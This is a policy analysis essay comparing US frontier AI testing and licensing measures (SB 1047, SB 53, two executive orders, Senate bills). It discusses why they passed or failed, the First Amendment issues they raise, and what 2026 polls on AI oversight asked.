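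The legislature had already dropped a proposed state regulator from the bill, but the largest opponents still opposed it. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version that would have created the regulator, called the Frontier Model Division. The final bill kept only a nine-member board, whose main job was to approve updates to the definition of a covered model.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gives three main reasons:

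- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the public could get a "false sense of security".
- It ignored how people used a model. A large system would face strict standards even when it did something basic, whether or not it was handling sensitive data or important decisions.
- Rules should follow evidence about what AI systems can do, and AISI and the state's own agencies were still collecting it.

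He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the argument that a state has no role in regulating such risks.

Newsom's objections to SB 1047 were not objections to testing itself. His complaint that the bill left out small models, if anything, supports a wider law, which fits poorly with his concern for innovation. His argument that rules should depend on how a model is used is stronger for a hiring tool than for a general-purpose model, since a developer can't know at release whether a customer will use it to write poems or attack a power station. Zvi Mowshowitz replied on his blog, thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. This understates what the bill required, because it also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whatever the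 company's policy said.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later is better evidence of what he objected to. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing, so the size threshold can't have been decisive. The new law dropped the earlier bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown requirement, the yearly audits and the suits for damages. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for companies' safety plans.

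### Five measures compared

The blocked Senate bill in the table below, proposed by Senator Mark Warner, would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to new models. The board would have been part of the Commerce Department and set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would also have had to write safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security.

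| | Who must test | Who may stop a release | Liability | Main opponents | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Nobody; companies report the tests they run | The company | Penalties for withholding information | Free-market groups, House Republicans | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | The company, or a court if the attorney general sued | Penalties tied to computing cost, plus damages | OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors, some Democrats in Congress | Newsom vetoed it |
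| SB 53, 2025 | Nobody directly; developers must follow their own published frameworks | The company | Fines, but no new claim for damages | Business and technology trade groups | In force since January 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Nobody; developers may offer access | The company, on the order's own terms | None | Critics of its secrecy, including Senate Democrats | In force; framework unpublished |
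| Warner's AI Safety Board bill, 2026 | Developers must give the board access and meet its standards | The company, subject to the standards | Enforceable standards; no reported claim for damages | Ted Cruz | Cruz blocked it |

The opponents had different aims. The companies that fought SB 1047 wanted fewer duties, or federal ones. In their complaint about the 2026 order, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Senate Democrats instead objected to unpredictable decisions and hidden standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Supporters of testing may also oppose a testing bill because of its other provisions. The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate for compulsory independent evaluations, but it also insisted that federal law should be a floor on which states could build. It might well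 fight a bill that required tests but overrode state laws.

### Six possible explanations

**The company keeps the release decision.** King & Spalding describes Warner's other bill, which would give the NSA 21 days of access, as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". A developer can accept a checkpoint if it knows it will get through. The table mostly fits this explanation, since SB 1047 restricted releases and drew the heaviest corporate opposition. Cruz's complaint about the AI Safety Board also fits, because he thought the bill gave the board and Commerce too much authority.

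But Nancy Mace and others attacked the 2023 reporting duty as government overreach, even though it could not have delayed a release. And Cruz is open to some powers to block a model. In September 2026 he was negotiating a draft that, Stan reported, would have let the federal government block one. He told the Senate that he wanted a role for "independent judges", so who holds the power seems to matter to him at least as much as whether it exists. If he meant courts, his preference is oddly close to the enforcement scheme in SB 1047.

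**Large developers already test, so a mandate requires little extra work from them.** This helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the 2023 reporting duty with only modest complaints. It can't explain the opposition to SB 1047, because the bill's biggest corporate opponents were already testing their models. The bill would have added legal exposure, since a judge might have decided how much a test result mattered, which companies that test voluntarily can decide for themselves. Existing testing therefore reduces opposition to a bare duty to test much more than it reduces opposition to a duty with legal consequences.

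**Security officials want the information.** Senator Josh Hawley defended his testing bill to Raw Story by saying that the government needed to be "tracking the national security risks, because that's a big one". On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Hawley argued in the Washington Post for mandatory pre-release testing on the same grounds. The security argument probably did more than any other to preserve federal testing under an administration that dislikes regulation. Trump dropped Biden's reporting requirement, but his own order gave the NSA a leading role in examining models.

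A state can't use the national security argument as easily, since California has no equivalent of the NSA and few people cleared to judge a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. That may be partly why SB 1047 fared worse than federal testing. The argument can also lead to measures stricter than testing. Officials cited national security when they took two Anthropic models off the market, which few testing bills would have allowed.

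NIST has no power to punish anyone. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 but endorsed the Senate bill to make AISI permanent in the same year, and the difference in enforcement is an obvious reason. Cruz's reaction to a Commerce board with enforceable standards also suggests that enforcement matters. However, he had also fought the 2024 bill for an AISI without enforcement powers. Putting a tester in NIST reassures companies but not those who expect it to gain such powers later.

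**"Testing" is a vague term, so people can support it before they agree on what it should involve.** On 29 September 2026 Warner told the Senate that he had "not talked to a single member on either side of the aisle" who saw no need to act. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, suggested the same day that companies work out "self-imposed regs" and perhaps some form of certification. Warner wanted a board with enforceable standards, but both men could have said that they supported testing AI models.

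Disagreement over testing mandates emerges when someone has to draft the bill. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators were split over how far to go, and 18 days later Semafor found it unclear whether they could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Even a finished bill can be read in different ways. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as barring a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, although the bill sets no pass mark. A supporter could call it modest data-gathering, an opponent could call it federal approval, and both could quote the bill in support. Licensing is much harder to read in such different ways because everyone understands that an agency can refuse a licence.

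**The measures that took effect were weak.** The three measures in the table that took effect, the two executive orders and SB 53, did not themselves restrict what developers could release. SB 1047 and the Safety Board bill would have done so, and both failed. One interpretation is that opponents tolerate testing unless it might change what a company does, in which case they treat it much like licensing.

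I find this the most convincing of the six, though it overlaps with the point about the release decision and may be circular.

Rules that few people mind usually pass, whatever their subject, so the better test is whether a demanding testing rule meets strong opposition even without a licence attached, as SB 1047 did. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is weak evidence to the contrary. It is demanding and has met little organised opposition, but it is still in committee and companies have had no urgent reason to attack it.

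### Too few cases

Five measures are too few to distinguish between six explanations, particularly because they also differ in year, level of government and party in power. Only two of them, SB 1047 and SB 53, got a vote in a full legislature. The bills that congressional committees approved in 2024 relied on voluntary participation, and neither a testing mandate nor a licensing bill for frontier models appears to have had a recorded floor vote in Congress.

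Cruz's objection also stopped Warner's bill without a vote. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that a request for unanimous consent had also failed in mid-September 2026 for an AI "emergency button" bill from John Kennedy, a Republican. That bill was about shutting systems down, so its failure suggests that the Senate was struggling to pass any AI safety bill quickly.

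The politics also changed between the cases. In 2024 the industry lobbied to stop SB 1047. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that technology companies' increasingly urgent warnings had met "political intransigence" in Washington. A mandate like SB 1047 might meet less corporate opposition now, or the companies might object again once they saw the text.

### Prior restraint and compelled disclosure

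Licensing may also be easier to challenge in court. Courts are especially skeptical of prior restraint under the First Amendment, where a rule stops people from speaking or publishing until an official gives permission. The best-known software case, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, arose after the government told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written in the early 1990s.

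In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. It reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another, so publishing it is expression.
2. The export rules made people get permission before they published.
3. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no duty to defend a refusal promptly in court.
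4. The licensing scheme was therefore an unconstitutional prior restraint.

The Bernstein decision gives opponents of AI licensing limited help. The appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the opinion is not binding precedent. The panel also stressed that it was not treating all software as expression. Nobody reads the billions of numbers in a model's weights to learn an idea, so weights are harder to defend as expression than Bernstein's source code. The free-speech argument is stronger for a researcher who wants to publish an open model than for a company selling access to a closed one.

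A careful licensing law could also avoid some of the faults the panel found. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a court review the decision promptly. A law that gave an AI agency 30 days to decide and required it to justify any refusal before a judge would be easier to defend in court than one that let the agency delay indefinitely. The informal arrangements of summer 2026 had none of these protections.

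Testing and reporting rules raise a different problem because the government has limited power to force people to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of required statements that are factual and uncontroversial. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can make advertisers include such information if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't too burdensome. Courts are less tolerant when a company has to express a view. In September 2024, a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories like hate speech and extremism.

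For AI, this suggests that requiring a company to give officials a model's score on a hacking test is legally safer than requiring it to publish an opinion about catastrophic risk. Published safety frameworks, like those SB 53 requires, fall in between. A rule that only gives the NSA access to a model may hardly involve speech, though a company could object on other grounds, such as trade secrets.

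Courts have not settled any of this for frontier models, because no American statute has yet required a licence or a government test for one. They also have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she was not prepared to treat it as speech at that stage.

The constitutional difference probably had little effect on the politics. Newsom did not mention free speech in his veto message, and Cruz reportedly objected to Warner's bill over authority, state laws and China. Lawyers would have much more to say about the difference if Congress passed a law.

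### What the polls asked

Large majorities of Americans favour stricter oversight of AI, and their poll answers give no sign that they distinguish testing from licensing as Washington does. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stronger AI rules, asked likely voters about a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. According to 720 The Voice's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026), 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents supported it. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, a vast majority would require companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if this slowed development, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll asked who should regulate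 AI.

| Pollster | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | A formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release | 68% in favour |
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September 2026 | The importance of guardrails for AI | 91% very or somewhat important |
| Quinnipiac | The same | Safety or innovation first | 81% safety |
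| Quinnipiac | The same | Slowing or stopping development to understand the risks better | Nearly 80% in favour |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Voters; published October 2026 | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% in favour |

None of these questions used the word "licence" or asked people to choose between a test and a permit. A "formal review" could mean a 21-day NSA examination or a full preclearance system, and a respondent who likes one might dislike the other. The 68% is therefore good evidence that people want the government to examine models, but weak evidence about what they want done when a model does badly. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test. This suggests that the public sees the two as parts of one policy,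 whereas in Congress a new agency has usually been harder to win support for than a test.

The wording of a poll question can change the answers a good deal. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Less than two weeks later, nearly eight in ten of Quinnipiac's respondents favoured slowing or stopping it. The samples differ, and the news people had just read may have differed too, but Quinnipiac's question also gave a reason that few people would oppose, to understand the safety risks better. "Guardrails" and "bipartisan" are similarly attractive words, and a question about "federal permission to release software" would probably get less support.

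People may also hold views that conflict in practice. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before innovation, but 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, and pollsters did not ask them to rank safety against staying ahead. Cruz and Warner could each accurately cite the poll to support his own position.
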